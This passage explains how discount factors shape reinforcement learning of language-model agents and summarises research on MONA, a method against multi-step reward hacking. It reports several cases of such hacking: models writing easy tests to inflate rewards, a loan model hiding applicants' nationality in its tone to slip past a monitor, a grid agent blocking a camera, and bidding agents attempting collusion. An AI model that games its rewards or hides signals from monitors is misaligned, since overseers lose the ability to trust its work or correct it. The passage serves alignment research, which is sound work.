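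At γ = 0, the model would get no credit for a failed program that leads to a good one. At a high γ, a poor turn can get a large reward for what later turns achieve. Baronio and colleagues compared γ = 0.4 with γ = 0.8, and tried the highest discounted score in place of the sum. The sum with γ = 0.4 improved most over eight turns, and they used it for the final model, though the highest score with γ = 0.8 did better with fewer turns. They judged each attempt by its fastest correct program, whichever turn produced it, so 0.4 was an algorithmic discount and not part of their goal.

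Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher* discounts only the rewards of successful attempts, which encourages shorter searches without ranking a long failure above a short one. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) instead discounts because rewards for individual turns don't otherwise reflect the order of the turns. *EPO* (2025) sets γ to 1 for simulated household tasks and science experiments, where the only reward is for success at the end.

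### A short horizon with a far-sighted reward

A designer may also lower γ to stop a model from planning something harmful. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) study reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward by doing something its designers wouldn't want. Some hacks take several steps, as when an agent first tampers with a sensor and then collects rewards that the sensor would have prevented. The researchers propose "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", or MONA.

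MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward, which is the same as setting γ to 0. To keep the agent useful over longer tasks, an overseer adds a reward for actions that seem likely to help later. The overseer must judge the plan without seeing how it turns out. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through steps the overseer approves of. If a hack earns reward later, that reward doesn't reinforce the earlier steps that set it up.

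In theory, this needn't make the agent worse. If the approval equals the highest expected return available after the action, the agent's best policy at γ = 0 is also best for the whole task. The compensating reward in the yard and warehouse example similarly added back the future value that a lower discount removed. If the approval comes from an expert's expected returns instead, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

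Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program, and its reward depended on how many of those tests the program passed. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not thoroughness. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 0.1, and the program then earns 1 for passing all the easy tests or 0.6 for passing 60% of the thorough ones. The returns are 0.1 + γ and 0.1 + 0.6γ, so the easy tests rank higher at every γ above 0 and tie with the thorough ones at γ = 0.

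The model trained in the ordinary way learned to write easy tests. Its programs scored well on those tests but badly on separate, high-quality ones. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training but wrote better programs. Each result comes from ten training runs.

In another setting, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to decide whether to grant each loan. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone. For example, it described the finances of a Welsh teacher favorably but cast doubt on the same figures when the applicant was English. Switching the nationalities sharply reduced its accuracy. The switch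 had no such effect on the model trained with MONA, whose decisions were about as accurate as they could be without using nationality.

The monitor made little difference. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinary model still hid them. The shorter horizon seems to have done more than the approval to prevent the hidden signals.

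The last setting was a small grid where an agent pushed boxes into a hole. Each box earned a reward of 1, and each step reduced the reward by 0.01. A camera was supposed to end the episode after one box, but an agent could block its view with one box and then push both in. Without a discount, blocking the camera earns more total reward unless it takes at least 100 extra steps. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent planned. When the approval was accurate, agents that planned only one step ahead pushed in a single box, and those with long horizons blocked the camera. As the approval became less accurate, agents needed a longer horizon to complete the task, though some horizons still gave good results without the agent blocking the camera.

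The source of the approval matters as well as the horizon. Another version of the loan experiment based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from the rewritten text. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its tone, even though γ was still 0. The approval now included the later outcome, so the agent could raise its immediate reward by influencing that outcome.

MONA has a drawback when the overseer doesn't understand the best plan. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts at first but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not learn to play it. They therefore did not recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025, and intended it for much more capable ones whose mistakes people might fail to notice.

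MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. Flattering a user within one reply is another such hack. Each step therefore has to be small enough for the overseer to evaluate properly.

The experiments leave some doubt about how well MONA would work in practice. The language-model tasks had only two steps, and in the programming task the researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement. In a separate test with simulated auctions, they expected ordinary training to make two bidding agents collude. The agents tried various ways of colluding but didn't settle on any, so there was no lasting hack for MONA to prevent. Farquhar and colleagues also cite Richard Ngo, who questioned the value of myopic training in 2020. A model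 can learn to pursue its own goals over many steps even if training never rewards it for doing so, and setting γ to 0 doesn't rule that out.
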